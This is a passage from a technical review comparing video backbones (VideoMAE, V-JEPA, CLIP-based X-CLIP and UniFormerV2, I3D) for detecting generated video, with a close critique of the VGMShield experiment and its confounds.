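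The linear layer also has to compress 1,536 values into 768, so it cannot keep everything. Pretraining does encourage it somewhat to keep differences between the two frames in a pair, because the decoder must rebuild both. When Tong and colleagues trained the model to rebuild only the middle frame of the clip, accuracy on Something-Something V2 fell from 69.6% to 63.0%.

Taking every fourth frame, as VideoMAE does on Kinetics, can also remove frame-by-frame flicker before the clip reaches the network, as SlowFast's even gaps do. Using consecutive frames preserves the flicker, but a 16-frame clip then covers only 0.64 seconds.

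### Masked-only and label-tuned checkpoints

The name VideoMAE can refer to weights trained only on the masking task or to weights from further training the same encoder on action labels, often on the same Kinetics clips. A description such as "VideoMAE-Base pretrained on Kinetics-400", which Cui and colleagues use, fits either. Readers can usually tell which one they have from the checkpoint file, since a masked-only checkpoint tends to include the decoder and a label-tuned one a classifier with 400 outputs.

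The choice of checkpoint matters most when the backbone is frozen. On Something-Something V2, a single linear layer on top of the frozen masked-only encoder reached 38.9%, against 69.6% with fine-tuning. One possible reason is that the encoder had never processed more than about 160 tokens at once before it received all 1,568. Action labels make the features more useful for related tasks. On AVA, which tests locating people's actions in video, they raised the base model's score from 26.7 to 31.8. Labels could help or hurt forgery detection. They may make the features easier for a small classifier to use, but they may also lead the encoder to discard fine texture that masking had preserved. A paper that reports a result for "VideoMAE" without naming the checkpoint doesn't settle whether labels help.

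Tong and colleagues found that pretraining on 42,000 clips from Something-Something V2 gave slightly better results on that dataset than pretraining on 240,000 clips from Kinetics. Pretraining clips that resemble the target videos can therefore help more than a larger number of less similar ones, which is a reason to repeat the masked pretraining on face videos before training the network to detect face swaps.

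*VideoMAE V2* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) scaled the method to an encoder with 1,011 million parameters and 1.35 million unlabelled clips. To make training at this scale practical, it also masked the decoder, which then rebuilds only a spread-out selection of the hidden blocks. This cut pretraining time by about a third. V2 also adds a stage between masked pretraining and fine-tuning on the target task, in which the encoder is trained on a mixture of labelled action datasets. A checkpoint from this middle stage has therefore already learned from labels, even if nobody has fine-tuned it on Kinetics specifically.

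### V-JEPA: predicting features

V-JEPA, by Bardes and colleagues, also hides about 90% of a clip, using large blocks that extend through time, and cuts the video into the same 2 × 16 × 16 units. But it predicts features of the hidden parts instead of their pixels:

L = ‖P(E(x), Δ) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

The encoder E processes x, the visible part of the video. The predictor P estimates the features of the hidden blocks from E's output and the blocks' positions Δ. The targets for the hidden part, y, come from Ē, a copy of the encoder whose weights are a slowly moving average of E's. Ē and the "stop-gradient" sg, which keeps the training step from adjusting the targets directly, help prevent the encoder from reaching a perfect score by producing the same output for every video.

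Bardes and colleagues trained two networks that differed only in whether they predicted pixels or features. With the encoder frozen, feature prediction reached 73.7% accuracy on Kinetics, against 68.6% for pixel prediction. On Something-Something V2, where motion matters more, the scores were 66.2% and 66.0%. The two networks were also within 0.2 points of each other after fine-tuning on Kinetics. Feature prediction therefore seems to help more by making information about appearance easier to use than by adding knowledge of motion.

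In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) enlarged the model and dataset and extended training from 16 frames to as many as 64. They present it as a strength that the method ignores unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each blade of grass. A forensic developer might worry about this, since camera noise is also unpredictable. But VideoMAE may be only slightly better in this respect, because pixel prediction penalises the network for failing to reproduce noise it has no way to predict.

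| Model | Predicts | Largest encoder (parameters) | Pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE | Pixels | 633M | One dataset per model, such as 240,000 Kinetics clips |
| VideoMAE V2 | Pixels | 1,011M | 1.35 million clips |
| V-JEPA | Features | About 630M | 2 million videos |
| V-JEPA 2 | Features | About 1,000M | 22 million videos and images |

Joint attention takes a lot of compute on longer clips. At V-JEPA 2's largest setting, 64 frames of 384 × 384 pixels give 18,432 tokens and about 340 million token pairs per layer, nearly 140 times as many pairs as in VideoMAE.

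### Detectors built on V-JEPA 2

An experiment on still images gives some idea of which traces V-JEPA 2 retains. In *Unifying Semantic Priors and High-Frequency Traces*, Teglia and Amerini (2026) repeated each image to imitate a video and classified the results as real, synthetic or tampered. With the encoder frozen, accuracy was 80.3%. Adding a separate branch that extracts fine noise raised overall accuracy to 84.9% and accuracy on tampered images from 72.5% to 85.5%, so either the frozen features lacked some useful information or the simple classifier could not use it. When Teglia and Amerini removed the noise branch and added small trainable networks inside the encoder's last three blocks, accuracy rose to 95.1%. The earlier blocks stayed frozen, so they must have been passing on useful traces. Because the repeated images contained no motion, the experiment did not test whether V-JEPA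 2 can detect faults over time.

*EA-Swin* (Mai, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) applied a frozen V-JEPA 2 to generated video. The encoder turns 32 frames into tokens at 16 time steps, and a trainable head compares them by alternating attention over time with attention over space. The head trained on clips from ten generators, including Veo 3 and Sora 2. On 15 other groups of clips, it reached 97.4% accuracy and an AUC of 99.7%. Some of those test groups are close to the training data. Two are from Kling and Pika 2, which are related to generators in the training set, and a group of unknown origin probably includes clips from Veo 3 and other training generators.

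The detector does not seem to depend on the finest texture. Blurring the clips lowered its AUC only from 99.7% to 99.1%. Its scores fell gradually as the input shrank from 16 time steps to two, which suggests that much of the evidence was available without a long stretch of motion.

Mai and colleagues also swapped the backbone while keeping the same type of head. V-JEPA 2 reached 97.5% accuracy, against 89.1% for DINOv3, an image model that also learns without labels. They attribute this gap to V-JEPA 2's training on video, but CLIP, which learned from still images and their captions, reached 97.4% with the same AUC as V-JEPA 2. This suggests that a trainable head can supply much of the comparison over time by itself. They did not try VideoMAE, so the test cannot separate the effect of predicting features from that of predicting pixels.

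## Video models built on CLIP

CLIP is an image model, and its training involved no motion. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. It still matched V-JEPA 2 in Mai and colleagues' test once a trainable head compared its frames. X-CLIP and UniFormerV2 turn CLIP into a video model by adding layers that connect frames. Many detectors instead apply CLIP to one frame at a time.

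### Matching images with captions

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Radford and colleagues trained both on batches of N = 32,768 pairs. Each batch allows N², or about 1.07 billion, combinations of an image with a caption, and only 32,768 of them are true pairs. The loss raises the similarity of the true pairs relative to the rest:

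L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between image i and caption j. The first term compares image i with every caption, and the second compares caption i with every image. The learned temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. At its starting value of 0.07, a caption whose similarity to the image is 0.1 higher than another caption's gets about four times the probability. At 0.01, the lowest value allowed, the same difference gives it about 22,000 times the probability.

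This loss favours features that help tell one caption from thousands of others. "A woman waving on a beach" fits a picture whether her hand has five fingers or six, so the sixth finger has little effect on the loss. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP struggled to count objects and was close to chance at judging the distance to the nearest car. On surveillance images, it picked the right description 91.8% of the time, but only 51.1% when the choices included a close but wrong description, such as one with a red car in place of a white one.

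Those tests rely on the text encoder, so the image encoder might still capture the missing detail. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) compared image vectors directly and found pairs of visibly different pictures whose CLIP vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95, but whose DINOv2 vectors had one below 0.6. DINOv2 is an image model trained without text. The search selected for such pairs, so its results don't show how common they are. *un²CLIP* (2025) lists orientation, quantity and viewpoint among the patterns that CLIP often gets wrong.

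CLIP's features also carry some information about the camera. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found that web photos with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land, so faint traces of the camera help to predict the caption. When they trained networks with CLIP's loss on data where this link was stronger, camera differences interfered more with recognising what a picture showed. In a separate test on an ImageNet classifier, blurring, recolouring and greying the training images greatly reduced sensitivity to camera differences. Random cropping was the only augmentation in CLIP's training, which therefore did little to stop the encoder from keeping these traces.

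### How X-CLIP connects frames

Ni, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding Language-Image Pretrained Models for General Video Recognition*, built X-CLIP around a small summary that each frame sends to the others. The base model takes 8 or 16 frames and cuts each into 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels. Besides the patch tokens, each frame has a class token, an extra vector that gathers information about the whole frame. Every layer then performs these steps:

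1. A linear layer turns frame t's class token into a message token mₜ.
2. The message tokens of all frames attend to one another. This is cross-frame attention: M̂ = M + CFA(M), where M contains all the messages.
3. Within each frame, the patch tokens, the class token and the updated message attend to one another: [ẑₜ, m̄ₜ] = [zₜ, m̂ₜ] + IFA([zₜ, m̂ₜ]). The frame thereby takes in information from the other frames.
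4. The layer discards the message and passes the remaining tokens through a small feed-forward network. The next layer makes a new message.

(The formulas omit a normalisation step before each attention operation.) After the last layer, a one-layer transformer takes only the class tokens, adds an encoding of each frame's position in time, applies attention across them and averages the results into one vector for the video.

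Step 3 reuses CLIP's attention weights, but step 2 and the final transformer start from random weights. X-CLIP therefore has to learn about time from its video training, usually on Kinetics, where a single frame is often enough to identify the action. In Ni and colleagues' tests, averaging CLIP's frame vectors gave 80.0% accuracy on Kinetics. Cross-frame attention raised this to 81.2%, and the final transformer raised it further to 81.7%.

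Frame order also has no effect until the final transformer. Before that, the position codes mark only where a patch lies within its frame, so shuffling the frames would leave each frame's features unchanged.

### Cheap but coarse

X-CLIP creates one message token per frame, so attention between eight frames takes 8 × 8 = 64 query-key pairs per layer. Most of its attention happens within frames. Each frame has 198 tokens, including its class and message tokens, so eight frames add 8 × 198², or about 314,000 pairs. VideoMAE's 1,568 patch tokens form about 2.5 million pairs per layer.

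The exchange between frames takes little compute, but the rest of the model takes much more. The base X-CLIP needs 145 GFLOPs for eight frames and 287 for sixteen, compared with 180 for the base VideoMAE on sixteen. VideoMAE merges frames in pairs, so it has half as many patch tokens to process.

X-CLIP's small exchange between frames loses spatial detail, because its cross-frame attention never directly compares a patch with the same patch in another frame. If a finger flickers inside a single patch, the class token first has to pick up the flicker from one of 196 patch tokens, and only the next layer can send it to other frames. If the class token weighted all patches equally, that patch would contribute about 0.5%. Trained attention weights are far from equal, but CLIP learned them for matching captions. A jump in brightness across the whole frame should be much easier to pass on. The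 patch tokens remain available after the last layer, so a readout can also compare them across frames directly, as Chen and colleagues' DeMamba module does.

Sampling adds to the problem with flicker, because a flicker that lasts a few frames will mostly fall between the sampled frames. Ni and colleagues spread the frames over the whole video, so eight frames from a ten-second clip are about 1.25 seconds apart. With a single pass per video, this gave 82.3% on Kinetics, against 77.8% for closely spaced frames. Wide spacing also puts both ends of a slow drift into one input, which I3D and VideoMAE can't do with their usual 2.6-second clips.

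### What the text side does

X-CLIP recognises an action by comparing the video's vector with a vector for each label, such as "swimming", and choosing the label with the highest cosine similarity. The text encoder produces a label vector c, which a small prompting module adjusts using the video's features. Water in the picture, for example, can help distinguish "swimming" from "running". The adjusted vector is c + αc̃, where c̃ is the module's output and α is a learned weight that starts at 0.1.

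Because its labels are text, X-CLIP can recognise actions for which it has no training clips. The text encoder helps less as training data grows. With two clips per action on HMDB51, replacing it with an ordinary classification layer lowered accuracy from 50.8% to 32.0%. With the full Kinetics training set, the same change lowered accuracy only from 82.3% to 81.6%.

A detector has only two classes and typically thousands of examples of each, so developers usually drop the text encoder and train a classifier on the visual features. *Unlocking the Hidden Potential of CLIP in Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2025), which deals with faces, uses a baseline that also discards the 256 patch tokens and keeps only the class token. *CMTA* (2026) instead keeps the text and tracks how the similarity between frames and text changes over a clip, on the theory that it changes differently in generated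 video than in real video.

### UniFormerV2

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *UniFormerV2*, also start from an image transformer, by default CLIP's, but let frames exchange information patch by patch. They insert a local temporal unit before the attention within each frame. For the patch at position p and time step t, the unit computes a weighted sum over neighbouring time steps:

y(t, p) = Σₖ aₖ · V x(t + k, p)

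V is a learned linear map, and the weight aₖ depends only on the distance in time, k. The unit is close to the temporal half of a factorised 3D convolution. Its weights can be negative, so it can learn the weights 1, −2, 1 and compute a second difference over time for every patch. A single attention head can't do this directly, because its weights are always positive. On Something-Something V2, the local unit reached 69.1%, compared with 65.2% for attention over time in the same place.

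UniFormerV2 also adds global blocks, usually to the last few layers. A global block has a single learned query that attends to every patch token in the clip and produces one video token. For 1,568 tokens, this requires 1,568 query-token pairs, compared with about 2.5 million token pairs for full self-attention. Each block's video token becomes the query for the next global block, and the model combines the last video token with the image transformer's class token.

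Li and colleagues measured what each addition contributed to accuracy (in per cent):

| Added to CLIP's image transformer | Kinetics | Something-Something V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.1 | 45.1 |
| Global blocks | 84.4 | 63.3 |
| Local units | 83.6 | 67.7 |
| Both | 84.4 | 68.7 |
| Both, with twice the frames, merged over time | 84.4 | 69.5 |

The additions make little difference on Kinetics. On Something-Something V2, where the labels depend on movement, they raise accuracy by 24 points, to about the same level as VideoMAE's 69.6%. UniFormerV2 probably preserves a small flicker better than X-CLIP does, because it compares each position over time separately. But like X-CLIP, it spreads its frames over the whole video by default, and the version in the last row halves the number of time steps at the input, so a fast flicker may be lost before it reaches the first local unit.

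### CLIP one frame at a time

The simplest CLIP detector came from a study of why detectors of generated images fail on new generators. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) tested a network trained to distinguish real photos from the output of one generator, ProGAN. When the fakes came from a latent diffusion model instead, the network correctly labelled 99.6% of the real images but only 3% of the fakes. It had learned to detect ProGAN's fingerprint and classified everything without it as real, so Ojha and colleagues call "real" a sink class.

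UnivFD uses features that were not trained to separate real images from fake ones. A frozen CLIP encoder turns each image into 768 numbers. One version finds the most similar real and the most similar fake image in a stored collection and copies the label of the closer one. The more common version trains a single linear layer on the 768 numbers. Trained on ProGAN alone, the linear version averaged 81.4% accuracy over 19 test sets. Training the whole CLIP network on the same task gave 60.6%.

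Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, proposed a compromise called Effort. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple terms:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σₙuₙvₙᵀ

Each term maps one input direction v to one output direction u, with strength σ. Effort freezes the strongest terms, which should hold most of what CLIP learned, and trains the rest. In the version that worked best on generated images, it trains only the weakest term of each attention matrix. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, that means training 1,024 + 1,024 + 1 = 2,049 numbers, or about 0.2 million over the whole encoder. Two penalties keep the directions perpendicular and the overall size of the weights steady.

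With ProGAN as the training set again, Effort averaged 95.2%. LoRA, a common method that adds a small trainable correction to frozen weights, reached 93.5% at its best setting. Most of the gain over UnivFD therefore seems to come from light fine-tuning, and less from how Effort chooses what to protect. Effort's protection is also incomplete. On general images, Yan and colleagues found that the features effectively used 479 independent directions in the original CLIP, 316 with Effort, 304 with LoRA and 238 with full fine-tuning. On faces, Effort kept 159 of 160 directions.

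The two papers disagree about full fine-tuning. Yan and colleagues got 86.2% with it and 81.0% with their own run of UnivFD, whereas Ojha and colleagues found that it did far worse than UnivFD. A badly chosen threshold can't fully explain the disagreement, because full fine-tuning also had a lower average precision in Ojha and colleagues' tests (73.4% against 93.4%), and average precision doesn't depend on a threshold. Different training settings are a more likely cause, so neither result is enough to tell whether a frozen CLIP is better than a fine-tuned one.

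UnivFD and Effort are image detectors. To use them on video, developers score several frames and combine the results; Yan and colleagues average the scores of 32 frames per face video. As *VICA* (2026) points out, this does not model relationships over time. Averaging ignores frame order, so shuffling the scored frames would not change a clip's score.

### Why CLIP may carry over to new generators

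Ojha and colleagues attribute UnivFD's success mainly to the breadth of CLIP's training. Encoders trained on ImageNet did worse, perhaps because ImageNet has fewer kinds of image and its class labels describe them less fully than CLIP's captions do. *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images* (2026) adds that real images form a tight cluster in CLIP's feature space, while most generated ones fall outside it. If so, a detector doesn't have to be designed for a particular generator, though an unusual real image might also fall outside the cluster.

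Such a detector can pick up signs of generation even when the content contains no mistakes. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) partly turned real photos into noise and had a diffusion model regenerate them. The copies showed the same content as the originals, but their scores moved towards fake. Cozzolino and colleagues traced the effect mainly to low and middle spatial frequencies. These frequencies survive resizing and compression better than fine texture does, which is encouraging for video.

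Training on captions doesn't seem to be essential for detecting generated images. In the same study, linear classifiers were trained on one version of Stable Diffusion and tested on ten generators. Their average AUC was 84.9% with OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, and 98.8% with the largest version of DINOv3, which learns from images alone. The models also differed in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of captions. Captions may help partly because some label pictures as AI-generated, as *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) suggests for a newer model called Perception Encoder. That can explain little about the original CLIP, which dates from early 2021, before text-to-image generators were widely used.

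Stojnić and colleagues think that sensitivity to camera and compression traces partly explains why some encoders detect generated images well. The same sensitivity makes detectors prone to relying on camera or compression differences instead of signs of generation. *Déjà VAE* (2026) cites a finding that linear classifiers on frozen features, including DINOv3's, almost entirely miss the traces left when a real image has only passed through a diffusion model's autoencoder, the part that compresses and rebuilds the picture. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) found that CLIP detectors had more trouble with high-quality diffusion images than with older fakes, and recommends combining them with detectors of low-level traces.

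### Why it may miss errors in motion

All of that evidence comes from still images. In a video, a hand that jitters by a few pixels fits the same caption in every frame, so CLIP's training didn't require the encoder to represent the jitter precisely. Using only the encoder's last layer, as UnivFD does, may make this worse. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) found that CLIP's early layers mainly encode colours and simple patterns, and its later layers mainly encode whole scenes.

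The plain model's low score of 45.1% on Something-Something V2 could have a cause other than this weakness. Adding only global blocks, which compare patch tokens across the clip, raised accuracy to 63.3%. Much of the information about movement was therefore recoverable from the frames, at least after fine-tuning, but the plain model lacked a good way to combine it.

CLIP-based video models should therefore do better on faults that affect the whole frame than on small, brief ones. The excessive smoothness that Wang and colleagues measured is a good candidate for detection, because it shows up even when each frame is reduced to a single averaged vector. X-CLIP's messages summarize each frame in much the same way.

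## The 2024 experiment that compared all three

Pang, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *VGMShield*, tested I3D, X-CLIP and VideoMAE on the same generated videos, apparently the first direct comparison of the three. VideoMAE did much better than the other two, but its lead is harder to interpret because the backbones received different numbers of frames and they tested only VideoMAE on generators missing from the training data.

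The first version of *VGMShield*, from February 2024, describes the accuracy as "nearly perfect". A July 2025 revision by Pang, Chen and colleagues lowers this to "over 90%" and adds an analysis of attention shifts, motion variations and frequency fluctuations in generated video. The scores here for each backbone and generator come from the first version. *VGMShield* also covers prevention, by adding faint changes to a photograph so that image-to-video models animate it badly, but that part uses none of the three backbones.

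### Matching fakes to real clips

The real clips came from WebVid-10M and InternVid, two large collections of captioned video. Pang and colleagues made the fakes with seven open generators: Hotshot-XL, I2VGen-XL, LaVie, Seine, Show-1, Stable Video Diffusion and VideoCrafter. I2VGen-XL and VideoCrafter each ran in two modes, one with an image as input and one with text alone, which made nine generation tasks. Together, the nine tasks produced 18,000 fakes, 1,000 per task for each collection.

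Every fake started from a real clip. Image-to-video models received the clip's first frame, text-to-video models received its caption, and some tasks used both. This makes it harder for a detector to tell real from fake by subject matter alone. Image-to-video fakes match their source clips more closely, since a caption leaves most of the scene unspecified.

The real and fake clips also differed in length. The fakes had 16 to 28 frames and lasted two to four seconds, whereas the 10 million real clips in WebVid-10M total 52,000 hours, an average of about 19 seconds each. Pang and colleagues don't specify how they picked frames from the longer clips. If they spaced 16 frames evenly, the frames would be more than a second apart in an average real clip but a quarter of a second or less apart in a fake, the same problem as in GenVideo. They also don't describe any step to give real and fake clips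 the same codec or original resolution.

Each detector had the form

f(x) = w(ε(x))

where ε is the frozen backbone and w is a set of trainable, fully connected layers. All three detectors trained for 20 passes at the same learning rate, on frames of 224 × 224 pixels.

Two models share the name X-CLIP. The paper's bibliography cites one designed for finding videos that match a text, but the code link leads to the one by Ni and colleagues. The paper's description of its model (built on CLIP, with cross-frame attention) also fits the one by Ni and colleagues.

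### Known generators

The easiest test used fakes from the same generator and video collection as the training data. Testing three backbones on nine tasks in each of two collections gave 54 results. On WebVid, all three backbones scored close to 100% on most tasks. Exceptions included X-CLIP on Seine and I3D on I2VGen-XL's image-to-video clips, both below 80%.

The backbones differed in accuracy on InternVid. VideoMAE scored above 90% there, as on all 18 combinations of task and collection. X-CLIP fell to about 62% on several tasks, with Stable Video Diffusion among the hardest. I3D also lost accuracy, particularly on several image-to-video tasks. If the test contained equal numbers of real and fake clips, as the pairing suggests, guessing would score 50%. In that case, X-CLIP had learned little that helped on those tasks.

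Pang and colleagues suggest that I3D struggles with fakes made from high-resolution images, and InternVid does have a higher resolution than WebVid. That may be right, but the collections differ in other ways too. WebVid's real clips may share a feature, such as a style of compression, that made them easy to recognise.

### Unseen generators

Pang and colleagues used only VideoMAE for the harder tests. The table gives its percentage accuracy on InternVid clips. For "new generator", the detector trained only on I2VGen-XL's image-to-video fakes. For "new source", the generator was the same in training and testing, but the training clips came from the other collection. For "both new", the detector trained on WebVid fakes from every task except Stable Video Diffusion and LaVie.

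| Generator and input | Both known | New generator | New source | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotshot-XL, text | 99 | 95 | 100 | – |
| I2VGen-XL, text | 99.5 | 94 | 99 | – |
| I2VGen-XL, image | 99 | – | 82 | – |
| Seine, image | 98.8 | 89 | 97 | – |
| Show-1, text | 99 | 72 | 94 | – |
| VideoCrafter, image | 98.9 | 65 | 80 | – |
| VideoCrafter, text | 99 | 62 | 92 | – |
| Stable Video Diffusion, image | 91.2 | 59 | 71 | 59 |
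| LaVie, text | 94.8 | 58 | 62 | 73 |

The detector's scores fell more when the generator was new than when the source was new. Over the eight tasks with a result in both columns, it averaged 98% when both were known, 87% with a new source and 74% with a new generator. The 74% is slightly too high, because it includes the text mode of I2VGen-XL, which is hardly a new generator for a detector trained on its image mode. Without that task the average is 71%. On four tasks the detector scored between 58% and 65%.

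The detector had no obvious advantage on fakes made from the same type of input as its training fakes. It was trained on image-to-video clips, but its two best results were on text-to-video clips, and its result on Stable Video Diffusion, which starts from an image, was nearly its worst.

Training on more generators improved detection for one of the two generators tested. The score on LaVie clips rose from 58% to 73% when the training set covered seven tasks instead of one, even though the source of the clips was now unfamiliar too. The score on Stable Video Diffusion clips stayed at 59%. Pang and colleagues conclude that, with enough training data, their method can accurately identify fakes from any model. The LaVie result is encouraging, but that claim is too broad when only two generators were tested and the score on one was 59%.

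These figures are accuracies, so some of the drop could come from a poorly chosen threshold. A detector that passes 98% of real clips but catches only 20% of fakes has an accuracy of 59% on a balanced test. Ojha and colleagues' ProGAN detector had similar results on unfamiliar images. An AUC for each generator would show whether a lower threshold could recover some of the lost accuracy.

The larger gap is that the experiment reports no results for I3D or X-CLIP on unseen generators. VideoMAE's lead on known generators doesn't establish that it would have beaten them on unseen ones, though it might have. Ma and colleagues, for instance, measured an average AUC of 61.2% for I3D and 57.7% for VideoMAE on AIGVDBench's closed-source generators.

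### Naming the generator

In the second experiment, every clip was fake and the network had to classify it by which of nine generation tasks had produced it. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time. On clips from a familiar source, VideoMAE reached 97% accuracy, I3D just over 60%, and X-CLIP 24% on one collection and 26% on the other. On clips from an unfamiliar source, accuracy was about 90% for VideoMAE, 50% for I3D and 20% for X-CLIP.

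Pang and colleagues call X-CLIP's result comparable to guessing, which slightly understates it, since 24% is twice the chance level. Still, the differences between the backbones are much too large to be explained by luck in choosing the test clips. VideoMAE's frozen features clearly contained information that a small classifier could use to identify the generation task.

It is less clear that the models had learned to detect traces of synthesis. No two of the nine tasks produced clips with the same combination of frame size and length. LaVie and VideoCrafter's image mode both made frames of 512 × 320 pixels, but LaVie's clips had 16 frames and VideoCrafter's had 28. Anyone could therefore identify the task behind each clip from the file's properties alone.

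The networks received frames of 224 × 224 pixels, but the original frame size may still have affected the images. I2VGen-XL produced frames 704 pixels high from an image and 256 pixels high from text alone. Shrinking a 704-pixel frame to 224 pixels combines about three rows of pixels into one, while a 256-pixel frame hardly changes, so the two will differ in sharpness and fine texture. If the frames were also squeezed into a square instead of cropped, their contents would be distorted by different amounts. A backbone that preserves fine texture could use these differences, and VideoMAE's pretraining gives some reason to expect it to preserve more texture than X-CLIP.

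The test with an unfamiliar source doesn't rule out that a network relied on traces of resizing. A generator with a fixed output size makes clips of that size whatever the prompt, so such a network would still do well. A better check would bring all clips to the same size, length and codec before training, then resize them again by random amounts. If VideoMAE still identified the generator 90% of the time, resizing would be an unlikely explanation.

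*VGMShield* also reports no detection or tracing results on recompressed clips. This matters in practice because video codecs can obscure or destroy the traces that distinguish generators, according to *SAGA* (2026), a later and larger study of how to identify a video's generator. A network whose only possible outputs are nine generators also has no "none of these" option, so it would assign a clip from a tenth generator, or a real recording, to one of the nine.

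### The heat maps

To find out why VideoMAE did better than I3D, Pang and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a method that colours in the parts of a clip that contributed most to a network's output. Let Aₖ(t, p) be the value of feature k at time step t and position p in some layer, and let s be the score for "fake". In its basic form, Grad-CAM first measures how strongly each feature affects the score, averaged over the clip, and then adds up the features with those weights:

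αₖ = average over t and p of ∂s/∂Aₖ(t, p)

M(t, p) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(t, p))

A region lights up when it contains features that push the score towards fake.

Both detectors concentrated on objects, many of them misshapen. I3D's map highlighted faces, fingers and a fence, and VideoMAE's highlighted bodies, fingers and a drain cover. The maps differed mainly in how they changed over time. In one clip, I3D's map stayed mostly on a fence at the left, while VideoMAE's started on the fence and soon moved to a person with distorted legs. In another, VideoMAE's map settled on a drain when the drain's layout became scrambled between frames, and also highlighted unnatural changes in water ripples. I3D's map highlighted neither. Pang and colleagues conclude that I3D relies mainly on spatial distortions and that VideoMAE also detects abnormal changes over time.

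The design of the two networks explains part of this more simply. I3D halves the number of time steps three times, as Carreira and Zisserman describe, so a 16-frame clip has only two time steps left in the last layers, while VideoMAE keeps eight. Heat maps usually come from a late layer. An I3D map made there could change position only once during the clip, with any frames in between interpolated, and it would have lower spatial resolution than VideoMAE's. I3D's focus would therefore look fairly fixed even if its earlier layers had responded to change over time.

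A bright region doesn't necessarily contain the evidence either, because late features in both networks can draw on all 16 frames. A token over the drain might reflect the scrambled drain, but it could also carry information about the whole frame.

Pang and colleagues also discuss only a handful of generated clips, which they chose as representative. For the task of naming the generator, they show four clips, all of which the I3D network had identified correctly. Its map highlighted a person's upper body in the Stable Video Diffusion clip and the background in the I2VGen-XL clip. They relate this to distorted people in Stable Video Diffusion's output and blurred backgrounds in I2VGen-XL's. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but four correctly identified clips can't show how often it holds.

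Changing the clips would be more informative than colouring them in. If VideoMAE depends on abnormal motion, replacing each clip with a single frame repeated 16 times should lower its scores for fakes more than its scores for real clips. Covering the drain should lower the score more than covering a patch of wall of the same size. Neither test requires new training.

### Frames, size and pretraining

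The three backbones differed in much more than architecture:

| | I3D | X-CLIP | VideoMAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames received | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| Frames in the backbone's own training | 64 | 8 | 16 |
| Earlier training | Labelled photographs, then labelled actions | Images with captions, then probably labelled actions | Filling in masked clips, then possibly labelled actions |
| Run time, detection | 11 minutes | 3 hours | 1 hour |
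| Run time, naming the generator | 48 minutes | 13 hours | 4.5 hours |

Pang and colleagues blame X-CLIP's poor results mainly on its eight-frame input. Ni and colleagues also built a version that takes sixteen, and the extra frames might well have helped. But X-CLIP also had eight frames on WebVid, where it detected most of the fakes almost perfectly, so the number of frames can't fully explain its sharp drop on InternVid. It also can't explain why VideoMAE beat I3D by more than 30 points at naming the generator, since both received sixteen frames.

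I3D had a different handicap because it received only a quarter of the frames it normally trains on, while VideoMAE and X-CLIP received clips of the length they had trained on. I3D might have done better with 64 consecutive frames, but the fake videos had at most 28.

Size is another possible explanation, as Pang and colleagues mention. They don't name the version of VideoMAE, but the base model's encoder has roughly 85 million parameters, about seven times as many as I3D's colour network. X-CLIP may not have been the base model, judging by the run times. Based on the computation needed per clip, the base X-CLIP with eight frames should be slightly faster than the base VideoMAE, but the X-CLIP they tested took almost three times as long as VideoMAE. A larger version of X-CLIP would explain this, but so would slow video-loading code.

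*VGMShield* doesn't specify whether its VideoMAE checkpoint had only masked pretraining or was also fine-tuned on action labels, so VideoMAE's advantage over I3D can't be credited to masked pretraining alone. If the checkpoint was fine-tuned, the advantage might come partly from combining the two kinds of training.

Evidence from another study suggests that training on captions was not X-CLIP's main obstacle. An ordinary frozen CLIP did very well when Mai and colleagues tested it on generated video. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Mai and colleagues used different generators and a more elaborate trainable head than a few fully connected layers. Still, X-CLIP's 62% may be due more to the head or the choice of X-CLIP version than to CLIP's features. Pang and colleagues also kept all three backbones frozen, and fine-tuning them could have changed the order.

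### The explanation from cross-frame attention

VideoMAE uses joint space-time attention, but Pang and colleagues attribute its stability on InternVid primarily to its "cross-frame attention mechanism". That mechanism is part of X-CLIP, as they correctly describe in their appendix.

They may have meant only that attention in VideoMAE reaches across frames, but it does in X-CLIP too, and X-CLIP did worst. The results would better fit a narrower explanation, that comparing individual patches across frames may preserve small faults that X-CLIP loses when it condenses each frame into a single message. Testing this would require two networks with the same pretraining and number of frames that differ only in their attention, and *VGMShield* has no such pair.

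### A fairer rerun

A fairer comparison would first match the real and fake videos in codec, resolution, frame rate and length, which would remove the most obvious shortcuts for telling them apart. It would then give all three backbones the same 16 frames, using the 16-frame version of X-CLIP. Because I3D would still be at a disadvantage with 16 frames, a second run with newer, longer fakes could give each backbone the clip length it was designed for.

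Pretraining is harder to equalise. I3D, X-CLIP and VideoMAE all have versions trained on Kinetics action labels, so a rerun could at least use those, and could add a VideoMAE with only masked pretraining to measure what the labels contribute. CLIP would still have learned from captioned images, and I3D from a much smaller set of labelled photographs. Any conclusion would therefore be about particular pretrained networks, but those are what developers choose between anyway. Testing two sizes of VideoMAE would give some idea of how much of its lead comes from having more parameters.

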